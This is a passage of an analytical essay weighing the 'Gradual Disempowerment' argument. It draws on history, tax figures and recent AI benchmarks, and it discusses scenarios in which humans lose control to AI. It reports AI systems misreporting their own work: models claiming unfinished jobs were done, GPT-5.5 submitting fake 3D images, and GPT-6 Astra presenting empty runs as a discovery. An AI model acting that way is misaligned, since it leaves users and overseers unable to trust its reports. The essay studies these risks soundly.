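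The economic explanation also has a gap. Von Knebel points out that schools take decades to produce gains, which spread across the whole country, so a single factory owner had little reason to fund them. Governments might take a longer view. Kulveit and colleagues credit investment in education with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations. They may well be right, but the Soviet Union and China also educated huge workforces, and neither country's rulers allowed competitive national elections while the Communist Party was in full control. Schooling may enable people to demand a say in government without making their rulers want to grant it.

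### Fear, war and conscience

Rulers sometimes give people rights out of fear of revolt. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson asked why elites in countries such as Britain gave poorer people the vote when they could have bought them off with money. They argue that poorer people wouldn't have believed a promise of money, because a crowd that threatens revolution eventually goes home, and the elite can then break its promise. The vote is harder to take back, and it lets poorer people secure redistribution after the threat of revolution has passed. Earl Grey, the prime minister who brought in Britain's electoral reform of 1832, reportedly said he aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

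A government may serve people because it fears them, even if it doesn't need their labor. Unemployed people can still revolt, and the government may give them food and votes to prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues include the threat of revolt in their account of why states respond to people, and they argue that AI surveillance and automated forces could remove it. But this broadens the premise a great deal. If "cooperation" includes not overthrowing the government, every government needs cooperation, and the claim is no longer specifically about work. Ending that dependence would also require machines that can watch and fight, rather than machines that can do accounts.

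Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This evidence is weak because gun ownership is a poor measure of the danger rulers faced in 1832 or 1848, which came from crowds, riots and soldiers who might refuse to shoot. In his review, he makes a better case for war as a cause. Rulers found it easier to raise large armies when they offered political rights in return, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars.

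The history of women's suffrage shows that whether a state serves the people it needs depends heavily on what it needs from them. Every economy has relied on women's work, but Swiss women couldn't vote in national elections until 1971. Swiss men had owed military service for generations and had voted since 1848. This fits the idea that states trade votes for soldiers much better than the idea that they reward labor. New Zealand, however, gave women the vote in 1893 after years of petitions, with no mass war to explain it.

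Moral belief can also help people who have very little leverage. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, while Caribbean planters still wanted the labor. Enslaved people helped bring about abolition, especially through a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831–32. Hundreds of thousands of people in Britain also signed petitions against slavery, though most had nothing to gain from ending it. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation. A defender of the dependence premise could reply that Parliament listened to the petitioners because it needed them, and that moral belief can protect people without leverage only if people with leverage hold it.

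### Pensioners

Retired people are a good test of the premise because they do little paid work, yet many governments are afraid to offend them. Since 2011, British governments have promised to raise the state pension every year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest, and have broken the promise only once. The Census Bureau found that 76% of US citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 presidential election, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. If governments served people in proportion to the work they needed from them, younger adults would fare better relative to retirees.

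The usual reply is that pensioners live in a society that still needs workers. Workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so they would turn on a government that let retired people go hungry. Most pensioners also worked for decades, and other people feel they have earned their pensions. The elections they vote in may also be safe partly because no government could run the country against the will of its workforce. If so, pensioners would be protected by workers' leverage, much as enslaved people in the colonies benefited from the leverage of British petitioners.

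This is a good reply to the claim that pensioners prove a whole population could retire and keep its power. But making it means giving up the claim that need alone explains responsiveness. Workers support pensioners out of affection, fairness and self-interest about their own old age, and the law gives retired people the same vote as workers. None of this is given in exchange for labor, and some of it would survive automation, at least for a time. People, including the officials and AI developers who held power, would still love their parents.

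The law might survive as well. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about gradual disempowerment by predicting that people will "retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". That assumes what Kulveit and colleagues question, since a vote has force only if officials, courts and the police act on the result. They also distinguish pensioners today from a population that lives entirely on public payments. The government now depends on taxes from most adults, but if it taxed AI to pay nearly everyone's income, nearly everyone would depend on the government instead. It could then threaten its critics' income to silence them, and few workers would be left who could protest by withholding labor or taxes.

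### Ideas and the people who hold them

The premise works differently for culture, because an idea can't bargain with anyone. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs and practices as spreading from person to person and competing for followers. A useful practice, such as a good recipe or a way of settling disputes, helps the community that adopts it, and a thriving community passes on more of its customs. A belief can also spread because it exploits a weakness in human psychology. But if it ruins the people who hold it, their community tends to fail, and the belief loses the people who would have passed it on.

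In 1856–57, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle and stopped planting because of a prophecy that the dead would rise and the British would be driven out. Tens of thousands starved, and the movement collapsed. The belief disappeared, as the theory predicts, but only after the deaths, so the protection is mostly for people who come later or live elsewhere.

This protection also works only against harm that threatens a whole community. Witch-hunters in early modern Europe killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, over about two centuries, and Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for much longer. These practices could last because a society can survive a great deal of cruelty to some of its members. Cruelty may even help a community defeat its rivals if it produces fiercer armies. Kulveit and colleagues call the protection imperfect and point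 out that selection favors whatever lasts, whether or not it makes people happy.

They expect AI to weaken even this limited protection. An ideology that spread among AI systems could survive after ruining its human followers, and AI could invent and test persuasive ideas much faster than people learn to resist them. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of instruction could then bring out similar behavior in models from other companies.

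Sydney did little harm, and it spread because people found it fascinating, so it still depended on human attention. It shows that a pattern of behavior can pass from one AI system to another through published text, but not that an ideology can survive without human believers. As long as people's lives are governed by beliefs they hold themselves, a belief that kills its followers will still run short of them. The more immediate danger is that AI makes harmful ideas spread faster, which can happen even while those ideas still depend on people.

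### Which version of the premise holds up

An institution's need for people can't be the only reason it serves them. Migrant workers in the Gulf have almost no political rights even though their work is essential, and pensioners have a great deal of influence while doing very little paid work. Whether need is the main reason is harder to judge. That is plausible for the bargains over taxes and armies that Tilly and Levi described, but nobody has measured need against fear, law and moral belief well enough to justify the word "majority". The best available evidence comes from oil, and it supports an effect in some autocracies since the 1970s, with little sign of one in rich democracies.

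The claim holds in a weaker form. Needing people is one of several things that lead institutions to serve them, and it works only when people are free to withhold what the institution needs and can do so together. Losing this support would still be dangerous, particularly because the others partly rely on it. Courts need officials to carry out their rulings, and elections need soldiers who will not help the loser stay in office. If machines did all the work in a country, its government would lose one reason to serve people, but whether the paper's prediction came true would depend on how well the other supports held.

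## How much replacement would be enough

A government could lose its reason to serve people long before machines did all the work, because it needs some kinds of work much more than others. Replacing half of a country's accountants with machines would leave its rulers about as dependent on the public as before, but replacing half of its police might make them less dependent. The capability premise may therefore be stronger than the argument requires, since it covers nearly all the work that institutions need people for. How much replacement would be enough depends on what work people can withhold, and on how much of it machines must take over before withholding it stops mattering.

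### Taxes

Governments in rich countries raise much of their money from work. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) reports that in 2023, the latest year with complete figures, personal income tax supplied 23.7% of tax revenue in the average OECD country and social security contributions supplied 25.5%. Corporate income tax supplied 11.9%. In the United States, income tax and social contributions together supplied 63.5% of tax revenue.

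Some income tax comes from dividends, rent and pensions, but employment was the largest source in all 29 countries where the OECD (2025) separated them. In ten of those countries, capital supplied less than 5% of income tax. Governments were still increasing their reliance on taxing work in 2024, when income tax revenue rose in 28 of 36 countries, partly because governments had raised tax rates on labor (OECD, 2025). Labor income also funds most pensions and health care, and the OECD warns in *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) that aging populations, and possibly labor-replacing technology, are putting that funding base under pressure.

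Employers usually deduct these taxes before paying wages, so one employee can't easily refuse to pay. Workers as a group could still withhold revenue by stopping work or taking cash jobs. How far would their income have to fall before the state could ignore the lost revenue?

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that labor in the European Union receives 51.9% of income and is taxed at about 37%. It puts the tax rate on capital income, which here includes the earnings of the self-employed, at about 19.6%. Suppose a state with these tax rates has €100 of income to tax, and every euro that workers lose goes to owners of capital. The amounts below are in euros and leave out taxes on consumption.

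| | Labor income | Capital income | Tax from labor | Tax from capital | Total tax | Labor's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 52 | 48 | 19.2 | 9.4 | 28.6 | 67% |
| Labor income halves | 26 | 74 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 24.1 | 40% |
| Labor income falls by 90% | 5 | 95 | 1.9 | 18.6 | 20.5 | 9% |

When labor income halves, the state loses €4.50, or about 16% of this revenue. It could recover this by raising the tax on capital income from 19.6% to 25.7%. If the economy also grew, so that capital income doubled while labor income halved, the old rates would bring in almost as much as before. The state could therefore survive the change fairly easily, but workers would still be paying 40% of these taxes, far too much for any government to lose. As far as revenue is concerned, workers would keep their leverage until labor income fell most of the way to zero.

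Bastani and colleagues model much milder scenarios. In their main one, automation makes the EU economy 12% larger, and the deficit grows by almost 1% of the economy's income if public services expand to meet demand. If services stay as they are, the deficit shrinks by about 1.5%. But if foreign investors supply all the new capital, the deficit grows even without an expansion of services, because much of the income escapes the country's taxes. A country that is home to the AI companies might therefore come to fund itself from their profits, while a country that only buys from them would still depend on taxing its workers and would collect less from them.

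Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a government could ever raise from labor. As a share of output, the limit is

s ÷ (1 + εs)

Here s is labor's share of income, and ε (epsilon) measures how much less people work when taxes take more of their pay. With ε at 0.5, the most a government could raise by taxing labor is 46% of output when labor receives 60% of income, and 14% when it receives 15%. Raising that 14% would require taxing wages at 93%, and it would still be less than the 17% of GDP that the average OECD country now raises from personal income tax and social contributions.

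They recommend moving to taxes on consumption, which bring in money even if nobody has a job. American taxes come to about 25% of GDP, and a consumption tax of roughly 37.5% would raise the same amount. The state would then depend on whoever does the spending. Chile and Colombia raise only about 15% of their tax revenue from personal income tax and social contributions. Chile gets more than half from taxes on consumption, and Colombia gets almost a third from taxes on companies. Both countries are democracies, so a state can answer to voters without taxing wages heavily, though most shoppers there still earn their money by working.

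AI that could do only office work might reduce tax revenue more than the number of jobs it replaced would suggest, because many of the best-paid jobs are in offices and high earners usually pay more income tax.

### Soldiers, police and officials

A government needs the cooperation of its soldiers and police to enforce its orders, and in most countries they make up no more than a few percent of all workers. When they refuse to act against the public, they protect people who have no leverage of their own. Machines that took over the work of soldiers and police could end that protection while nearly everyone else kept their jobs. Of all the losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe, this one depends least on what happens in the labor market, but it does require machines that can do physical work, often against resistance. Replacing only some soldiers and police would matter too, because a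 ruler who needs fewer of them can more easily keep them loyal.

Civil servants can withhold their expertise and signatures. Most of their work is cognitive, but governments still rely on people more than companies do. In the figures Bastani and colleagues use, employees receive 78% of the value added in public administration, defense, education and health care, compared with 46% in the rest of the EU economy. Part of this gap comes from how statisticians value public services.

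Officials can also lose influence while keeping their jobs, like a judge who signs whatever the AI drafts. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes testing for this by sending officials cases they should reject and seeing whether they approve them. The test is useful because people can rely heavily on AI without losing power. A programmer who has AI write all her code, for example, may be getting more of what she wants. One reader pointed out that the test would miss officials who spot a problem but keep quiet because they fear liability.

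The threshold in administration is therefore low. AI only has to be reliable enough that officials feel checking it is a waste of time. But officials who have stopped checking can start again if enough of them still know how to do the work.

### Production and spending

In Korinek and Suh's model, a strike by all workers could still stop the economy after wages had collapsed. But workers seldom all strike at once, and what a smaller group can achieve depends on who else could do its work. If only specialists, such as power grid technicians, can do the tasks that machines can't, then only those specialists have leverage. If anybody can do them, employers can replace strikers with unemployed people. Either way, most workers could lose their leverage while the economy still needed people for much of its production.

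High unemployment doesn't make strikes hopeless, however. In the winter of 1936–37, when more than a tenth of American workers had no job, strikers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, and held them until the company recognized their union. The strikers' organization and tactics mattered as well as the scarcity of their labor, which is one reason to distrust any exact percentage at which workers would lose their leverage.

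Production also involves a lot of physical work. If AI did every office job and nothing else, the people who drive trucks, repair power lines and build data centers could still bring the economy to a halt. AI could not remove the leverage of workers in general without capable, affordable robots.

Consumer spending is different because consumers lose influence when their income shrinks relative to other buyers' income, even if no machine takes over their buying. Suppose an economy has 100 households that all earn the same wages, and ten of them also own all the capital. If labor receives 60% of income, the 90 households without capital have 54% of all income to spend. If labor's share halves, they have 27%, and if it falls to 10%, they have 9%. Their influence over what companies produce shrinks along with their income, with no threshold at which it suddenly disappears. Public payments could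 restore that influence, but only while the government kept making them.

### Making and spreading culture

AI can write songs and political arguments without robots, and machine-made work could outnumber human work even if every human artist kept working. That alone wouldn't make people lose control of culture, because they can withhold their attention and belief as well as their creative work.

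Tom Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that AI may produce most culture, but that people will still decide what succeeds as long as they have most of the money. Some people will fall for manipulative content, as they already do on social media. Davidson expects them to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy the people who are flourishing.

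Kulveit replied that this takes people's preferences as given, when culture largely creates them. His example was a set of anonymous accounts on Twitter (now X) that people in India and Pakistan run for small payments. He thinks these accounts influence the American right, including Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people running them. If he is right, a group can influence a culture without much money. But the account holders succeeded by attracting attention, which their audience could still have withheld.

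Another participant in the discussion thought AI might make manipulation easier to resist. The French court read Voltaire despite his hostility to it, because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were nearly as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. If groups that favored human control funded only 1% of AI-made content, that 1% might be as engaging as the rest, and people could choose it. The share of culture that machines produce is therefore a poor measure of who controls culture. AI that persuades people better than humans do would be more dangerous than AI that replaces most writers.

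### Power for a few, or for nobody

Most of the losses described so far would still leave some people in charge. If workers lose their bargaining power, employers gain it, and a ruler with automated police is more powerful than before. Most people losing influence to a few would be a disaster for democracy, but "Gradual Disempowerment" concludes that humanity as a whole, including owners and rulers, loses influence.

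Davidson thinks the paper gives little reason to expect this. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but like Wiblin he expects the income to go to the human owners of capital, who can have highly capable AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, people could tax those wages heavily. Competition might also leave the AI with nothing to save, because anyone could run more copies until each earned only enough to pay for its computing power. A participant replied that this reasoning implied no company could grow, since competition would push its costs up to its revenue. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend and turn the surplus into a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the cost of computing power, though he expected them to come close.

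Davidson makes a similar argument about the state. He expects only a few countries and AI companies to be dominant, and pictures dozens of people controlling them. If these people have solved alignment, they can ask their AI to warn them before they lose control, as a sceptic on LessWrong also argued. Davidson therefore doubts that they would compete so fiercely that they all lost control anyway. He grants that this happens in some coherent scenarios, but guesses that they are about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

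He also objects to treating every decision that people hand to AI as a loss. People can be selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might give them more of what they want than they could get by deciding for themselves. He adds that because the process would be gradual, people could learn from its early stages and respond better than they could now.

### Davidson's case for the other side

Davidson then tried to build the most convincing version of the argument he had criticized. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs of countries. Their AI doesn't seek power, but it doesn't fully serve its users' interests either. Using it gives an advantage over competitors, so nearly everyone uses it.

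People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some decide that an AI's own projects are as worthwhile as anything humans want, and others stop caring about what happens in 20 years. Most prefer an AI that tells them all is well, and companies sell it to them. In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that gives them very little value and spends more than 99% of the resources on its own aims.

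Davidson also had to explain why the people in charge wouldn't stop this. In this version there are hundreds of them rather than dozens, and they expect to stay alive and comfortable. Rival countries can't make a deal because neither can trust the other's AI. One country's AI would have to inspect how the other trained its AI, and the other would refuse for fear that the inspector would pass on its secrets.

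He found this story coherent but doubted that culture would change so drastically, partly because cultures often change when older generations die, and he expected people to live much longer. He also thought that AI mild enough not to seek power would probably help researchers finish solving alignment.

In his second attempt, Davidson assumed that alignment was solved. In this scenario, companies could make truthful AI, but nobody sells it because customers prefer flattery. The companies come to believe what their own products tell them. The few people who insist on the truth own less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose every vote. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though he didn't consider it a large risk. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and he thought this honesty might carry over to other subjects.

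### Owning without controlling

The best replies to Davidson accept that people may keep owning everything but deny that they will control it. Kulveit pointed to Britain's tax office, which still collects revenue in the king's name, although the monarch has lost almost all of the large say he had centuries ago in how to raise and spend it. Shareholders might likewise keep receiving income from companies whose decisions they could no longer influence or understand. Their property would also be safe only as long as the state could and did enforce their rights to it. A participant who answered on Kulveit's behalf added that workers who lose their savings can earn more, but people who live only on investments may starve if they lose them.

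The British monarchy, which Duvenaud also used as an example, shows that legal ownership can outlast control, but it is poor evidence that control can pass quietly from all humans to machines. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that it took a great deal of violence to turn kings into figureheads. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs knew what might happen if they resisted. Their power also went to other people.

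A stronger reply concerns whom a government's AI would serve. Kulveit thinks Davidson is wrong to picture a few dozen people controlling a large state, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution. An AI that carried out the aims of the American government as a whole could reduce officials to approving its proposals, which might leave no person with real power. An AI that obeyed the president personally would concentrate power by turning the republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight this. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee losing power and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

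One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that the leaders might see it coming and accept it. Some would take a bargain in which they stayed rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then did as it pleased. Each person who accepted would gain an immediate advantage, which would put pressure on the others to accept too. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to divide the benefits. The co-author also expected safe AI to perform considerably worse than unsafe AI, so competition could keep people from using an alignment solution they already had.

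AI might also come to own resources, and Kulveit and colleagues consider the possibility of AI systems that own themselves. Korinek and Lockwood model an economy in which an AI owns all the capital and uses part of its output for purposes that don't benefit people. They suggest that something similar could happen if human owners already had more than they could spend and put nearly all their profits into building more machines. Taxes on human consumption would then miss most of the economy. In a simple version of their model, the best policy is to tax the AI's capital at the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year, whatever the AI's goals are. The revenue could support people very well in a fast-growing economy, but only if a government could still make the AI pay. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* leaves this stage aside because it occurs only in the most extreme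 forecasts.

Davidson is right that lost wages alone don't lead to everyone losing power. That would also require AI to take over the work of directing companies and governments, and the people it works for to be unable or unwilling to take that work back. Mowshowitz, who finds the paper's conclusion convincing, expects humans to lose power after AI has become superintelligent, even if each system does what its users and developers want.

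Whether AI replaces ordinary workers still matters to this stronger conclusion, because workers the economy can't do without could help take back control. One participant in the discussion observed that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people remained economically indispensable. For everyone to lose power permanently, AI would have to replace both the people who give orders and the people who could refuse to carry them out. It wouldn't have to replace therapists or musicians, because their refusal to work wouldn't threaten anyone's control.

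| Conclusion | What AI must be able to do | Does this require near-total labor substitutability? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and managers lose influence over particular decisions | Routine cognitive work, reliably enough that people stop checking it | No |
| Most people lose influence to a few | Most paid work, including much physical work, and enough security and administrative work that rulers need only a small staff | No, because a small group of people can remain essential |
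| Everyone loses influence | Direct companies and governments better than people can, and do all the work that people could stop in order to regain control | Almost, though people could keep jobs that give them no leverage |
| People can no longer secure food and land | All of the above, with robots that can maintain and expand the machine economy without human help | Almost, with the same exception |

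## How much human work AI can do and has replaced

AI has improved a lot since Kulveit and colleagues published their argument. The evaluation group METR estimates that in January 2025 the best models had about a 50% chance of finishing a software task that would take a skilled person roughly 40 minutes. As of December 2026, the best models often finish tasks that would take a day or more. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

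AI kept advancing in 2025. But the capability premise covers nearly all the work that institutions need people for, and most of that work has little in common with proving theorems, so tests on ordinary jobs are better evidence of whether the premise holds.

### Office work

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals from the same field compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. In the first results, they rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of cases (Gizmodo, *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks*). By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). On tasks of this kind, AI had caught up with professionals within a year of the Gradual Disempowerment paper's publication.

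GDPval leaves out much of what a job involves. It gives models only one attempt at each assignment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. OpenAI estimated that models work about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, but the estimate counts only the cost of running the models, not of reviewing and correcting their work.

Scores are much lower on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a client would accept it. When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, about twice the runner-up's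 score, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

Better models were only one reason for the jump. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* mentions that the newer models also had stronger software around them. The Chinese technology site 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains that a second AI played a demanding client and sent poor work back for revision. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. American export controls interrupted its evaluation after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest.

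The projects were worth $600 each on average, or $144,000 in total. Although $150 is well below that average, a client who tried Fable 5 on every project could pay as much as $930 for each acceptable result, and would have to inspect five failures to find it. AI would be a bargain if the client could tell in advance which projects it would do well. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Cheaper models can do some of those tasks, but the strongest AI is not yet the cheapest way to do every job.

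Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 464* that although the index has risen, people's comparative advantage may expand too. The index can't measure any such expansion because its list of projects is fixed.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents, a set of multi-hour assignments in banking, law and consulting. They expect AI to become more useful as scores on all three rise, but warn that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. The best model already scores 75.5% on APEX-Agents, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, yet banks and law firms still employ a great many people.

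Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work to make the test more like a real job. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

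In October 2026, the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of the models' work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important discovery about the models.

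Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

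The trial covered only eleven tasks at one demanding research group, but it helps explain how AI can improve quickly without replacing many people. If a report meets 82% of the requirements, somebody still has to read all of it to find what it missed. Once a model is good enough, though, it can take over a task quickly. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

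### Reliability

An employer can hand a whole job to AI only if it can carry out many steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. Models that detect and fix their own mistakes can do better, but many don't detect them.

Zapier, which sells software for automating office tasks, tests AI on workflows that run across several applications. Its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports one analysis in which 72% of the failures by Anthropic's Opus involved telling the user that the job was done. The figure was 84% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for Google's Gemini. Newer models are now the best, but the problem also appeared in the Remote Labor Index, where GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D design. An evaluator could detect this only by opening the 3D file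 and inspecting its geometry.

Having another AI check the work doesn't yet solve this. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried automated judges, the judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. Checking a design properly means opening it in the right program and looking at it as a client would, which is hard for AI too.

Models are getting better and faster at using computers. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

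When AI falsely reports success, it becomes more expensive to use well, because a person has to check all its work. Institutions may still rely on it, because busy officials may not check.

### Physical work

Robotics was the weakest part of the capability premise in January 2025 and probably still is, but robots have improved very quickly in the past few months. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks of robot control. The share of tasks that the best system could complete at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% between August 2025 and August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. The two best systems are now general-purpose language models, ahead of anything designed specifically for robots. Playground, which sells evaluations to robot developers, also found that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

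In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis put language models in control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice runs per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Fable 5.2 in 43, according to *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026).

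GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models loaded only five dishes in total, so they can't yet replace household staff. The models were better at tasks where working out the answer is a large part of the work, and worse at grasping and placing awkward objects.

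Tests on physical robots show similar progress from a lower starting point. The robotics company XDOF has two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%, as the Chinese technology site 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

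How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to move the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. A model's score therefore reflects the whole machine, and a better controller can raise it without any improvement in the model.

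Robots have done best in places that people have arranged to suit machines. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, which the company called a proof of concept. If the robot handled one part a minute, it would make more than two mistakes an hour. A factory might tolerate that if one person could watch over many robots. That failure rate would probably be harder to accept in plumbing, where the work is in a different building every day and one mistake can cause a flood.

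People who know robotics well have misjudged its pace. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges for robots said he had "wildly underestimated what's possible". He had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch. Robots learned to do both using only cameras, by training on recordings of people doing the tasks by remote control.

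### What happened to the engineers

Few organisations have given AI as much of their work as Anthropic has. In an October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae reported, Anthropic said Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Those figures don't show that the engineers became less necessary. With 45 times the output of 2024, people could write just over 2% of the code and still write as much as they did then. The engineers increasingly direct Claude and review its work instead of writing code line by line. A fast-growing company can use the extra code without cutting staff, but a company whose customers don't want more software might keep only a few reviewers.

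Anthropic also estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and AI judges rated other AI systems generously in the Remote Labor Index, so it deserves some caution. Even half that figure would be a large increase in six months.

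The engineers may have gained leverage, since each now directs far more output and losing ten of them might hurt the company more than it would have in 2024. But nobody can read 45 times as much code as carefully as before, and engineers who approve most of it unread are in the same position as the judge who signs whatever the AI drafts. Neither figure measures how often engineers reject Claude's work or change its direction, which would be better evidence of their influence than the share of code they type.

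Most workplaces have given AI much less of their work. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* cites Epoch's own polling, which found that people who use AI at work mostly use it for only part of a task. Demand for freelancers has shifted between types of work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours of work. Both companies stand to benefit from that finding, and it doesn't cover clients who stopped hiring freelancers because ChatGPT could do the job.

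### Jobs and pay

If AI had already replaced a large part of the workforce, official statistics should show it. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, low by historical standards, although employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*).

Labor's share of income has fallen, but AI can't explain most of the fall, because much of it came between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before chatbots could do people's jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labor's share at 53.8% of output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. That figure covers nonfarm businesses and isn't directly comparable with the 60% of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues cite.

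White-collar work shows more signs of trouble. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly reduced white-collar jobs by not hiring, according to the report, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*.

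The report treats AI as a possible cause. But in April 2023, GPT-4 was one month old and could do very little office work unsupervised, so something else probably started the decline. Interest rates had risen sharply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI could still be why hiring hasn't recovered.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. This is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people whom employers nationwide lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. Companies may exaggerate AI's role because that explanation sounds better to investors than weak sales, or hide it to avoid bad publicity. Goldman also estimated that construction linked to data centers employs 319,000 more people than its earlier trend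 would suggest.

One of the most careful studies, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found that chatbots had made no measurable difference to workers' pay or hours. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, and linked their answers to official records. The data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. This is strong evidence about 2023 and 2024, but the workers were using chatbots that answered questions, not agents that could work alone for hours.

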